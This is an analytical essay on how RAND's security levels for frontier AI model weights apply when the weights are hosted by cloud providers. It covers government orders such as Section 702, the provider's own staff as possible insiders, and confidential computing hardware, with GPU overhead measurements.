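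Other parts of the provider's operation are almost impossible to verify from outside. A customer can't inspect the firmware on every server, watch the technicians or confirm that the provider's internal logs are complete. It also can't easily rule out an emergency access route missing from the published design. It can ask the provider where its engineers work, who approves their changes and who has break-glass access. The Defense Department was far better placed than most customers to get such answers, but Microsoft still left its foreign engineers out of the security plan.

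## Governments that compel or enlist the provider

A government may be able to reach a cloud provider's servers without hacking them or bribing employees. It can order the company to help, pay it for a secret arrangement, buy it or send in soldiers. RAND mentions all of these methods in different parts of its list of attack vectors, but it doesn't discuss a government order to a cloud provider as a separate case.

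### Orders and secret agreements

RAND's clearest reference to governments compelling or enlisting suppliers is in its introduction to supply chain attacks. An attacker can undermine a supplier secretly, for example by hacking it, or use other kinds of influence. As an example of such influence, RAND says governments "may require this by law or have secret agreements with supplier companies". A cloud provider is a supplier, so the example covers both a law that forces it to help and a deal it makes willingly.

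One of the examples is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines' encryption. This gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. To detect this, a customer reviewing its suppliers, as the SL2 benchmark requires, would have had to discover who really owned the company.

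RAND also cites a Chinese law that works less directly. It requires people who find a "zero-day" (a software flaw unknown to the software's maker) to report it to the state before telling the maker. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. Some of those flaws could be in software that cloud providers in other countries use.

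One of RAND's attack vectors under human intelligence is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly let an outsider in, often secretly and for money. But RAND's only example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI connected to internet service providers' networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet use with court authorisation. RAND's list of attacks therefore includes lawful surveillance by a government in its own country. The footnote doesn't support the example, because it cites an FBI page about Robert Hanssen, an unrelated spy case.

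"Organizational leverage attacks" use financial or legal power over an organisation to force it to give access. That power may come from an investment or grant that looks innocent at first. An investor might also encourage the organisation to use another institution's software, which could compromise it without its ever realising. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

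Some cloud providers invest in the developers they host. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A government with power over such a provider might also gain some of the provider's influence over the developer. The SL4 benchmark includes vetting investors and suggests US government guidance on foreign ownership as a starting point, but that guidance would give an American developer little reason to worry about an American cloud provider.

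RAND scores organisational leverage at 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Approved access has the same scores except for a 2 at OC3. RAND's rule therefore requires a defence against approved access at SL3 and against organisational leverage at SL4.

SL4 includes the measure that best fits approved access, a policy that third parties never get access to the weights, with instructions for employees on reporting suspected violations. If a senior official of the organisation is involved, employees might report it to the FBI. That could stop a corrupt executive, but it would be little use against a government request like the ones behind Carnivore. The policy also covers the developer's leaders, who may know nothing about an order sent to their cloud provider.

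### Seizure by force

On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers to break into data centres across the country. The soldiers held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND uses this as an example of military takeover, which it considers possible only for states and exceptionally large criminal organisations. It thinks such groups could carry one out fairly easily, but at enormous cost and with a high risk of retaliation.

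The risk of retaliation matters more when a military attacks another country than when it seizes data centres at home, as soldiers did in Myanmar. RAND also suggests that foreign militaries might attack frontier models if the models became important enough to national security, and compares this to the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

Disk encryption would give little protection if the servers were still running, because the soldiers could force the staff to help copy the weights from memory. A developer in another country might be able to shut down its servers remotely, but only if it learned of the raid in time.

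### The foreign-state assumption

In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect their weights than this analysis implies if they are in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power to conduct cyber or physical operations at home.

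This assumption affects the scores because the experts had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to attack, given the cost and risk, as well as whether it could. A foreign intelligence service that approaches a provider's executives risks exposure and the arrest of its agents, while the provider's own government can serve the provider with a legal order. A score of 3 for OC4 might be reasonable for the foreign service but far too low for the home government.

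RAND's warning is about the country where the organisation is based, but a cloud customer may have to consider three countries. If a French developer rents servers in Ireland from an American company, the US government could send an order to the provider, and the Irish police could enter the building. The developer would miss both risks by looking only at the history of French intelligence.

RAND doesn't say which countries it means. Its examples include American agencies acting at home, such as the FBI's use of Carnivore and the border officers who pressured a NASA employee to let them search his work phone. It also cites the 231 cyber operations that US spy agencies carried out in 2011 to show the scale of state operations. By capacity alone, these agencies would clearly belong in the highest attacker classes.

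In the benchmarks, however, governments are mostly a source of help. At SL2, developers report severe breaches to law enforcement. At SL4, they seek help from counterintelligence agencies, if possible, in monitoring employees with direct access to the weights. At SL5, the national security community might supply a short list of trusted hardware makers, but a developer that relies on a government to choose its hardware can't expect that hardware to keep the same government out.

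The benchmarks therefore trust the developer's home government. That may be acceptable to an American developer using an American cloud, since few companies seek immunity from their own country's courts. For a foreign developer on the same servers, the US government is a foreign state that might want to secretly copy the developer's weights, which is the threat RAND assumed.

### Whether a lawful order is an attack

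The better reading of RAND's framework is that an order to the provider can be an attack, at least when the developer hasn't agreed to it. The sentence on supply chains explicitly includes legal requirements, and Carnivore operated with court approval. One could argue that a lawful order is outside the framework because RAND set out to study theft and unauthorised access, and a court order is a form of authorisation.

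It is hard to say which level should protect against a government that compels the provider, because RAND classifies attackers by their people, time, money and skill, and legal authority doesn't depend on any of these. Preparing an order might take one official a few days, about as long as an OC1 amateur's attack. A country with no notable hackers could still force its way into a data centre on its own territory. The definition of OC4 includes legal cover among a state's resources, so SL4 is the most natural level for a defence, but that doesn't account for weaker states that can also compel a provider.

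RAND doesn't score this risk separately. State operations score 5 for attacks through services and equipment, but that score covers legal orders together with hacking, tampered hardware and every other attack in the category. The benchmarks also have no measure specifically for government orders to suppliers.

### What Section 702 can demand

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows what such an order might involve. It lets US intelligence agencies intercept the electronic communications of foreign nationals outside the country, and there are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). American telecommunications and technology companies often help, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

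The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's procedures and the categories of intelligence it wants to collect, but doesn't approve each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence can then send a directive to a provider, which must supply the information, facilities or assistance the collection requires and keep the collection secret. The government pays for the help, and the law protects the provider from lawsuits over it. In practice, this is close to the paid and covert cooperation that RAND calls organisationally approved access, except that a provider that wants to refuse has to persuade the court.

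The law already applied to companies that store or process data for the public, including cloud providers. In 2024, Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A company that only houses or maintains servers might therefore receive a directive. A developer that moved from a large cloud to its own machines in rented data center space wouldn't necessarily be beyond the law's reach.

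Section 702 expired in June 2026. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House had failed to pass a short-term extension. Existing court orders still allow collection until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House had passed a renewal lasting until April 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. In late November, Congress still hadn't agreed on a renewal.

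Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, Banner and Backbone reported. He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that internet communication companies wouldn't refuse to comply. Before the lapse, some telecommunications carriers had indicated they might stop participating because of the legal risk, according to Broadband Breakfast.

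Section 702 would be a poor way to get an American developer's weights. The government can't use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the law generally treats a company incorporated there as American. The government would need another legal tool, such as a search warrant, which it could serve on either the provider or the developer.

A foreign developer using an American cloud is more exposed. The government can target a foreign company to collect foreign intelligence, and a model with military or hacking uses could plausibly count as foreign intelligence. It is less clear that weights are the kind of communication the law covers, because its best-known uses involve calls, texts and emails. But developers send weights between servers over networks, and US law elsewhere defines electronic communications broadly enough to include data transfers. An order for weights is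 therefore plausible, but far from certain to survive a challenge.

The developer's email would be an easier target. Section 702 was written to collect messages like those of an engineer abroad who uses an American email service. Like the mailboxes that Storm-0558 read, these messages could contain information that helps someone steal the weights later.

### Stored data and technical help

An order for technical help requires the provider to do something new, rather than hand over data it already has, such as a file or a record of who used an account. The provider might have to connect a device to its network, as with Carnivore, copy the memory of a running server, or send altered software to one customer.

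A 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI shows why the difference matters. Apple gave the FBI backups it held of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. But it refused to obey a court order to write software that would weaken the phone's passcode protection. The FBI then got into the phone another way, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could decide how much help the government could demand.

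The government relied on a different law in that case. Section 702 explicitly covers both information and assistance, but its wording doesn't settle how much new engineering the government can require. What either kind of order could obtain also depends on who holds the encryption keys:

| Where the developer keeps the key | Order for stored data | Order for technical help |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's key management system | Readable weights | Readable weights |
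| In its own system, which releases the key to a rented server to run the model | Encrypted weights | Possibly readable weights, copied from the server's memory |
| In its own system, which never releases the key to the provider's machines | Encrypted weights | Encrypted weights |

If the developer holds the encryption keys, a provider ordered to turn over stored data can supply only an encrypted file, so the government has to ask the developer for the key. An American developer would then know about the request and could challenge it, while a foreign developer might be beyond the reach of US courts. The SL5 benchmark also rules out any backup method of recovering lost keys, which would leave even less for someone else to hand over.

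These keys protect much less against an order for technical help while the model is running. By then the developer has released the key to the rented server, so on an ordinary hypervisor the provider could copy the weights from memory without requesting the key again, and the developer's key log would show nothing unusual. The third arrangement avoids this problem but limits the provider to storage.

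AWS says its Nitro System limits what its staff can do. If these limits work as described, they would make such an order harder to carry out, because AWS couldn't simply copy the weights. It would have to write, test and sign new host software, which would take longer, involve more people and give the company a stronger reason to object. But AWS controls that software, so it can't prove that a government could never make it change the design.

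A developer might ask its provider to report any government request for its data, but the provider couldn't legally disclose an order that required secrecy, as a Section 702 directive does.

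## Levels 1 to 3: from provider as safeguard to insiders of unstated employer

A developer has to protect its weights only from the attackers its security level is meant to stop, even if others could reach them through the cloud provider. At SL1 and SL2, these attackers are outsiders with modest means, and the benchmarks rely heavily on the provider to keep them out. SL3 adds insiders, but it's unclear whether they include the provider's employees.

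### SL1: the provider's building as the safeguard

The SL1 benchmark's only measure for the physical security of the weights is to keep them mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers. RAND assumes that these providers have locks and guards, and doesn't ask the developer to check.

Trusting the cloud provider is reasonable at SL1 partly because the cloud copy may well be the best protected one the developer has. SL1 lets developers keep some copies elsewhere, including on laptops, which are prohibited only from SL2 up.

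RAND also treats rented machines as part of the developer's own systems. At SL1, employees must keep sensitive data "internal", which means on the organisation's devices, networks or "cloud instances" (the virtual machines it rents). A file on a server that Amazon owns and maintains therefore counts as internal. Similarly, the encryption rule requires at least 128-bit encryption for weights in storage and when they cross an untrusted network, but RAND's example of such a network is the internet, not the provider's own network.

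Several other SL1 measures work only if the provider is honest. The access log must show which account opened the weights and when, but a host administrator could copy them from the server's memory without using any of the developer's accounts. Machines with sensitive access need a "root of trust", a component that anchors checks on a machine's startup code, but on a rented server the provider chooses and configures that component. Under the supply chain measure, the developer looks into the reputation of important software before adopting it, including whether trusted organisations already use it. The largest cloud providers would easily pass that check.

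Relying on the cloud provider is not a serious weakness at SL1, because the attacker is an amateur who is unlikely to take a job running the provider's servers to steal a model. RAND also acknowledges that SL1 stops only the most trivial attackers. Its experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, so relying on the provider at these levels doesn't seem to have been controversial.

### SL2: insiders outside the threat model

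At SL2, the data centre must have guards and admit only authorised people. If the developer uses the data centres of standard cloud providers, RAND says "this requirement is satisfied", so the developer doesn't need to see an audit or visit the site. The measure keeps strangers out, but the provider alone decides which technicians, cleaners and contractors to admit. SL2 is stricter about the developer's own offices, where the developer must own and manage the ID readers that control entry to secure areas.

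The encryption measure is harder to classify. It requires 256-bit encryption, with all keys stored in a key management system such as Google's Keystore. Users must also authenticate before using a decryption key, for example with a password or a physical device, so that the protection doesn't depend only on a program's permission rules.

A developer could meet this requirement and exclude the provider by deriving the key from a password that only the developer's staff know. An engineer on the provider's storage service then couldn't produce the key. But someone would have to type the password before a restarted server could resume work, even at night, so a developer with paying users will usually prefer an automatic system. In an ordinary cloud, the provider's identity system then authenticates the server, and the provider's key service releases the key. This also seems to meet the requirement,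 but it relies on the provider for both steps.

One SL2 measure does protect the weights from some of the provider's staff. It bars sending readable weights over "public or unencrypted channels", which include a private cable inside a data centre if its traffic is unencrypted. If the developer follows the rule there too, a technician who taps the cable gets only encrypted data.

Elsewhere, SL2 depends on the provider at all five points of access:

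| Point of provider access | What SL2 relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Guards and entry controls, which a standard cloud satisfies automatically | Authorised staff can tamper with a running server |
| Firmware | Security updates on production systems within 21 days | The provider could supply an altered update |
| Host software | Ordinary updates, with no separate protection for memory | An administrator could copy the weights while the model runs |
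| Accounts and identity | Physical security keys and limited permissions for the developer's staff | The provider could issue a valid login of its own |
| Key management | Encryption with keys in a managed service | The provider could change who may use a key |

A developer could implement every measure in the middle column and still lose its weights at any of these points, so SL2 depends on trusting the provider at all of them.

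RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A developer that reaches SL2 has dealt with many common attacks from outside, so a dishonest employee may be the easiest way left to steal the weights.

The main check on providers is the supplier review, under which they must meet the developer's security requirements. But the review doesn't limit what someone inside a provider can take, as the Microsoft breaches showed. Also, an SL2 developer doesn't have to protect its weights from its own insiders, so a provider that only matches the developer's security wouldn't have to protect them from its own insiders either.

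### The narrow reading: the developer's employees

SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and it should stop either a crime syndicate or an insider threat. If "insider" is read narrowly, as someone who works for the developer, the developer would have to guard against its own head of research but not against a cloud provider's employee who administers the server the research runs on.

The definition of OC3 supports this reading. It describes insiders as "within the organization" and gives the example of a senior member of the organisation's research team. Elsewhere in the report, "the organization" normally means the AI developer. RAND also says that the definition of each attacker class overrides its title, so the phrase "insider threats" in OC3's title can't widen the definition by itself. Other passages mention "company employees" and "disgruntled employees". These are only examples,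 but they suggest the developer's own staff more readily than a cloud provider's technicians.

Many of the measures against insiders also depend on the powers of an employer. The developer must run background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees must know that the developer monitors how they use the weights and will prosecute tampering aggressively. The outside team that tests the developer's defences receives an employee's credentials so it can act as an insider.

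A developer can do all of this with its own staff but almost none of it with a provider's. The insider threat programme also relies on colleagues noticing when something is wrong, and the developer's staff can't notice changes in provider employees they have never met. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where employees were convicted of taking material. In almost 40 percent of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

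*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer work in the same series, also keeps insiders and suppliers apart. It extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and presents its own levels as building on them rather than replacing them. At level 3, it lists insider threat programmes and supply chain assurance as separate items. This is mild evidence that RAND thinks of a supplier's employees as a supply chain problem, although the separate listing doesn't rule out a person falling under both.

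### The broad reading: anyone with access

On the broad reading, an insider is anyone who can misuse legitimate access to the weights, whoever employs them. The SL3 measure on supply chains best supports this reading. It covers any "supply chain provider whose employees, code, or services could access sensitive organization materials", including the weights. The developer must ensure that each of these suppliers has security commensurate with its own.

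Because the wording mentions employees and says "could access", it covers a host administrator who is able to get in, even without the developer's permission. The SL2 version covers vendors and suppliers in general, and requires a review only of new ones. At SL3, RAND clearly expects the developer to consider the people who work for its suppliers, though it doesn't call them insiders.

At SL3, defenders should also assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities". An attacker might be an insider, know about unreported software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. This supports the broad reading a little, because an administrator at the provider has access that a developer could easily forget. But the passage doesn't mention suppliers, and a competent security team shouldn't be surprised that a provider can read memory.

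The guidance that RAND recommends for the insider threat programme supports the broad reading more strongly. It comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) defines an insider as someone with authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. A developer that followed this guidance would find it hard to justify not treating the people who repair its servers as insiders.

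The narrow reading also causes a problem at SL2, because excluding insiders would no longer exclude the provider's staff. An OC2 attacker is one capable person with "no preexisting access to the organization", and a Google administrator who has never had a login at the AI company could fit that description. SL2 would then have to stop the same people it relies on to protect the building and the servers. It makes more sense to count the provider's staff among the insiders SL2 leaves out, in which case SL3 should cover them along with the other insiders.

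The definitions of these classes fit provider staff badly, but that doesn't mean RAND decided to trust them. RAND may not have thought about provider staff when it defined the classes, which would explain the poor fit.

### The SL3 measures on a rented server

The measures offer another way to test the two readings. If SL3 is meant to stop the provider's staff, some of its measures should work against a host administrator who can copy memory on an ordinary hypervisor.

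| SL3 measure | Who must carry it out | Would it stop a host administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised weight storage | Developer | No |
| Secure cloud network | Provider, once the developer chooses it | No, though fewer people may have the job |
| Dedicated devices | Provider, once the developer pays for them | No |
| Swept premises | Provider | No |
| Permitted interfaces | Developer | Only if it uses an isolated network |
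| Multiparty authorisation | Developer for its code, provider for host software and firmware | Only if it also covers the administrator's commands |
| Two independent security layers | Developer, probably with the provider's help | Only if one layer survives control of the host |

#### Where the weights are

Centralised storage keeps the weights in a few managed places so that researchers can't make another copy whenever they like, and fewer copies are easier to monitor. But a running model's weights have to be in some server's memory, and centralised storage doesn't stop that server's administrator from reading them there.

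If the weights are in a cloud, SL3 requires a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon keeps separate from its standard cloud and staffs with US citizens. This reduces the number of possible administrators and may make them easier to vet, but doesn't by itself change what they can do. A special cloud also doesn't guarantee close control over who works on it. For example, Microsoft's escorts pasted commands from engineers in China into systems for the Defense Department. AWS's Nitro servers are designed to deny administrators access to memory, but SL3 doesn't require that design.

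This measure also shows that RAND thinks a developer can reach SL3 in a commercial cloud, so the benchmark probably doesn't rule out every cloud.

The rule on dedicated devices prevents the weights from sharing a machine with less secure uses, and specifically with other organisations. It protects against another customer on the same server breaking through the hypervisor, but the hypervisor still belongs to the provider. The rule may even help a dishonest technician, because a machine reserved for one customer is easier to identify.

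SL3 also requires dedicated devices for encryption keys, where the requirement is more useful. Ordinary cloud key services store many customers' keys on shared hardware. A strict reading of SL3 would require a unit reserved for the developer, which large providers sell. If only the developer can administer that unit, an engineer on the provider's key service can't change the rules for using the keys. This improves on SL2, but it protects only the stored weights. Once the rented server has the key and has loaded the model, the host administrator can still read the weights.

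#### Guards and searches

SL3 doesn't repeat the statement that a standard cloud satisfies the physical requirements. Every route from a public area to the machines must now have at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Physical security must be handled by the developer's organisation or a high-end security firm, "as opposed to by the building owner".

That is awkward for a cloud customer, because the provider may own the building. RAND was probably thinking of landlords, since it accepts cloud storage in the same benchmark. Still, an SL3 developer would have to find out who guards the site, while an SL2 developer didn't have to check whether it had guards.

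SL3 also requires frequent searches for intruders, for example every hour, and careful searches for unauthorised devices, for example every month. In a commercial data centre, only the provider can arrange these. A monthly search might find a device that a technician had attached to a server, but possibly weeks after the device had copied the weights. Neither kind of search would detect an administrator copying the weights remotely.

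#### How people use the weights

The permitted interfaces are probably the strongest SL3 protection against the developer's own staff. Even authorised users can't read the weights directly and must use a software interface that makes copying them difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface.

The developer can restrict staff to functions that its security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's output. The reviewers have to consider repeated calls, because someone could use a function that returns a single weight to copy the whole model. Another option is to let researchers run any code they like in an environment that limits how much data can leave. The last option is to let them work freely on a network with no outside connections, in a room that nobody can enter or leave with a storage device.

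For the environment with restricted output, RAND suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. A copy compressed to a quarter of that size would still take more than 20 years. The host administrator can bypass the interface and its limit by copying the memory directly, which could take only hours.

An isolated network would cut off remote administrators. It would also stop the provider from managing the servers in the usual way, so the developer would no longer be buying an ordinary cloud service. RAND considers isolation promising but expensive and hard to expand, and a developer can choose another option instead.

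SL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code with restricted output, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts thought the total should be in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If every administrator able to copy a server's memory counted, a large provider's administrators might fill all 20 places, leaving none for the developer's staff. The limits make more sense if they count only people the developer has given access.

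The same part of the benchmark has a rule that is harder to explain: "No third-party service has access to the weights." A cloud provider is a third party, and on an ordinary hypervisor it can read the weights. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most of the clouds that SL3 otherwise allows. Two readings avoid the contradiction. "Access" could mean permission, so that the rule stops a developer from giving a monitoring company a login but doesn't affect the developer's cloud provider. Or the rule could allow a cloud only if the provider's staff have no technical means of reading the weights.

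RAND more likely meant the first interpretation. The second would give SL3 a real defence against host administrators, but that is a lot to infer from one sentence, especially when the benchmark doesn't mention confidential computing until SL4.

Multiparty authorisation has a similar problem of scope. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and there must be no way to bypass the check. Sensitive code includes anything that affects the system's security, so on a rented server it would cover the hypervisor and firmware. The developer can't enforce the rule there, so the provider would have to. That would make it harder for one engineer to release a malicious update, but it wouldn't stop an administrator from using powers that the approved software already provides, unless the provider also required a second person to approve each command.

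SL3 also requires frequent comparisons between the software in use and a protected master copy, which RAND calls a "gold image". Again, only the provider could normally do this for the host software. The comparison could reveal an altered hypervisor, but it would not detect an administrator using an unaltered one to copy the weights.

#### Two independent layers

SL3 requires two layers of security, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers must examine each layer separately, and if either fails, the system's security is considered to have failed.

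Many security layers that look independent on a rented server can fail together. A developer might count its login system and its restricted interface as two layers. They protect against different mistakes by its own staff, but they rely on the same host software, so a host administrator can bypass both. Encrypting stored weights with a key held outside the host would add a separate layer. Weights in use would need protection that the administrator couldn't defeat, such as confidential computing that works as intended.

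Applied strictly, this is the SL3 measure most likely to keep a host administrator out. But RAND justifies it as protection against occasional unknown software flaws and new methods of attack, and doesn't mention suppliers. A developer could reasonably choose two layers to counter those dangers without checking whether either would protect the weights from a dishonest provider.

### Which reading has more support

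In the report, "insider" most naturally means someone who works for the developer. The report defines the word that way, and nearly all the people in its examples and its measures for insiders are the developer's employees.

But SL3 also has to stop crime syndicates, and RAND's experts rated bribery as likely to work for OC3 attackers. The description of that attack doesn't limit the bribes to the developer's employees, so a host administrator bribed by a syndicate is within the SL3 threat model even on the narrow reading of "insiders."

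The two readings then differ only over a provider employee who acts alone. It would be strange for SL3 to cover an administrator who steals the weights for a bribe but not one who steals them out of resentment, since both have the same access and the same technical defences would stop them. This, the supply chain measure and the trouble that the narrow reading causes at SL2 make the broad reading the better account of what SL3 is supposed to withstand, so the developer can't exclude the provider's staff from the threat just because someone else employs them.

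The benchmark is less demanding than that goal. It covers provider staff mainly by requiring suppliers to have commensurate security, which could mean following the same rules as the developer or only meeting a similar overall standard. If the provider has to follow the same rules, its administrators can't have direct read access to the weights, and an ordinary hypervisor isn't enough. If a similar standard is enough, the provider could qualify through background checks, logging and good management while its administrators keep their access to memory.

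RAND doesn't say which interpretation it means, who should assess the provider or what evidence to accept. The looser interpretation fits better with a benchmark that allows commercial clouds and doesn't call for confidential computing until SL4. But a developer that adopts the looser interpretation can meet every item on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen by a single host administrator.

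## Level 4: hardware meant to keep the provider out

SL4 is the first level whose benchmark includes measures that could stop a host administrator from reading the weights. The attackers considered at this level include intelligence agencies and leading state hacking groups, which can bribe a cloud provider's employees or place their own agents among them. RAND also expects these attackers to know many software flaws that nobody has fixed. At the points most critical to security, "any software assurances or general-purpose hardware are no longer considered trusted". Developers have to build the most important protections into hardware, which RAND says may mean changing how data centres are set up.

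On a rented server, this rule prohibits relying on the hypervisor, which is software running on a general-purpose processor. But the rule applies equally to the developer's own programs. RAND bases it on what state attackers can do and doesn't mention distrust of cloud providers.

### The conditions for confidential computing

SL4's main protection for weights in use is confidential computing. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the operating system and hypervisor shouldn't be able to read or alter. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step in protecting weights. But in mid-2024 the technology was still new on GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, and RAND judged it wasn't ready for production, so the benchmark lists it as "when available".

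RAND sets three conditions for using it:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks. RAND notes that the GPU versions of the time had none.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs its response, and it can't output the weights, the key or anything else.

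These conditions apply to everything outside the TEE, which on a rented server includes the provider's hypervisor, its management processor and the administrators who use them. None of the conditions names the cloud provider, or anyone else, as the party to keep out.

A TEE "can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed", according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). RAND may have chosen TEEs mainly to stop hackers who take over the host, but the same protection would also stop the host's owner.

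The condition on physical attacks is the strongest hint that RAND was thinking about people at the site. Attaching a device to a memory chip requires someone in the room, and in a commercial data centre that person is usually one of the provider's technicians or contractors.

The condition on code also restricts the developer, because its engineers can't log in to a running model and inspect it. Meeting the condition also takes a lot of auditing. Elsewhere in the SL4 benchmark, RAND warns that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. Confidential computing can't help if one of those dependencies lets an attacker run commands inside the TEE, where the weights are readable.

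### Releasing a key to a rented server

Suppose a developer wants to run a one-terabyte model on a rented server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The developer encrypts the weights on its own premises, uploads the encrypted file to the cloud, and keeps the key in a key service it runs itself.

The provider then starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has and computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.

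Software inside the virtual machine creates a temporary public and private key and contacts the developer's key service, which replies with a random number. The processor puts this number, the fingerprint, its own firmware version and the public key into a report, then signs the report with a key that Intel vouches for. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The GPUs produce similar reports, which NVIDIA vouches for.

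The key service checks that the signatures are genuine, the firmware is up to date and no debugging mode is on. It also compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer audited. If every check passes, the service encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The provider's network carries the message, but only that virtual machine has the private key to open it.

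The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights inside its protected memory and pass them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes hardware that works this way and also encrypts the links between the GPUs. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs discuss such systems for both users' data and model weights.

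| Step | Whom the developer has to trust | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and uploading the weights | Its own staff and key service | Copy, delete or withhold the encrypted file |
| Starting the virtual machine | Intel, and the authors of the software inside | Refuse to start it, or load altered software and change the fingerprint |
| Signing the reports | Intel and NVIDIA, including their control of the signing keys | Block the reports, or attack a chip physically to steal its signing key |
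| Checking the reports and releasing the key | Its own key service and its list of approved software | Block the key, so that the model can't run |
| Running the model | Intel, NVIDIA and its own audited code | Cut the power, study the timing and volume of traffic, or tamper with the hardware |

This arrangement removes the provider's account and identity system from the decision to release the key. An intruder with a forged login token, like those used in the Storm-0558 attack, might still download the encrypted file, but couldn't use the token in place of the chip's report that the key service requires.

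The developer now depends heavily on the chip makers. If Intel's signing system failed, or someone forced Intel to misuse it, a false report could look genuine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a foreign developer that worries about US government orders to its cloud provider has much the same reason to worry about orders to the chip makers. RAND separately requires a source-code audit of all hardware at SL4, and says that GPUs and network cards are a particularly large gap.

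Some cloud providers also design their own AI chips, including Google with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. An attestation report from one of those chips would have the same weakness as one from AWS's Nitro Enclaves, because the provider would be vouching for itself.

The example also doesn't meet RAND's condition that the TEE generate the key and never share it, because the developer's service created the key and kept a copy. To comply, the developer could send the weights over an encrypted connection straight into the TEE, which would encrypt them again with its own key before storing them on the server. There would then be no copy of that key outside the TEE for a thief or a court to obtain.

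The strict version is less convenient because every server would need a separately encrypted copy of the weights. If a server broke down, its key would be lost and the developer would have to send the weights again. The developer would therefore still need a master copy somewhere, and SL4 says that weights may be stored only in physically separate, protected setups. RAND doesn't say whether keeping an encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, as the developer did at the start of the example, breaks that rule.

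### GPU support and its cost

The hardware has become much easier to get since RAND's report. NVIDIA shipped its first confidential GPU, the H100, in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog. By 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were marketing confidential computing for AI, and in May 2025 Google announced confidential servers with H100s.

Two studies from 2026 measured the protection's overhead on Blackwell, the NVIDIA chip generation after the H100's. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested B200 chips. Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, which sells confidential computing, tested the newer B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. Each study compared the same workload with the protection on and off.

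| Workload | Chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure calculation | One B300 | 0.2% |
| Conventional ("dense") models, standard software settings | One B300 | 13–14% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, standard settings | One B300 | 25–28% |
| Conventional model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Conventional model, adapted software | One B200 | Under 1% |
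| Mixture-of-experts model, adapted software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates almost as fast with the protection on. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, because each transfer has to cross an encrypted boundary. Standard software makes many small transfers and is designed to run them in the background while the GPU works. With the protection on, these transfers can delay the GPU.

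Software changes can recover most of this loss. Yin and Wang closed 57 percent of the gap for one model by changing a single setting. They also cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Asad and Grunseid got their best results with NVIDIA's own software changes.

Both companies have a reason to show that the slowdown from confidential computing is acceptable, and many of the B300 results come from single runs. But both teams published bad results for standard software, and they explain the losses in similar ways. A frontier developer has the resources to rewrite its serving software, so it probably couldn't use speed as an excuse for leaving the protection off.

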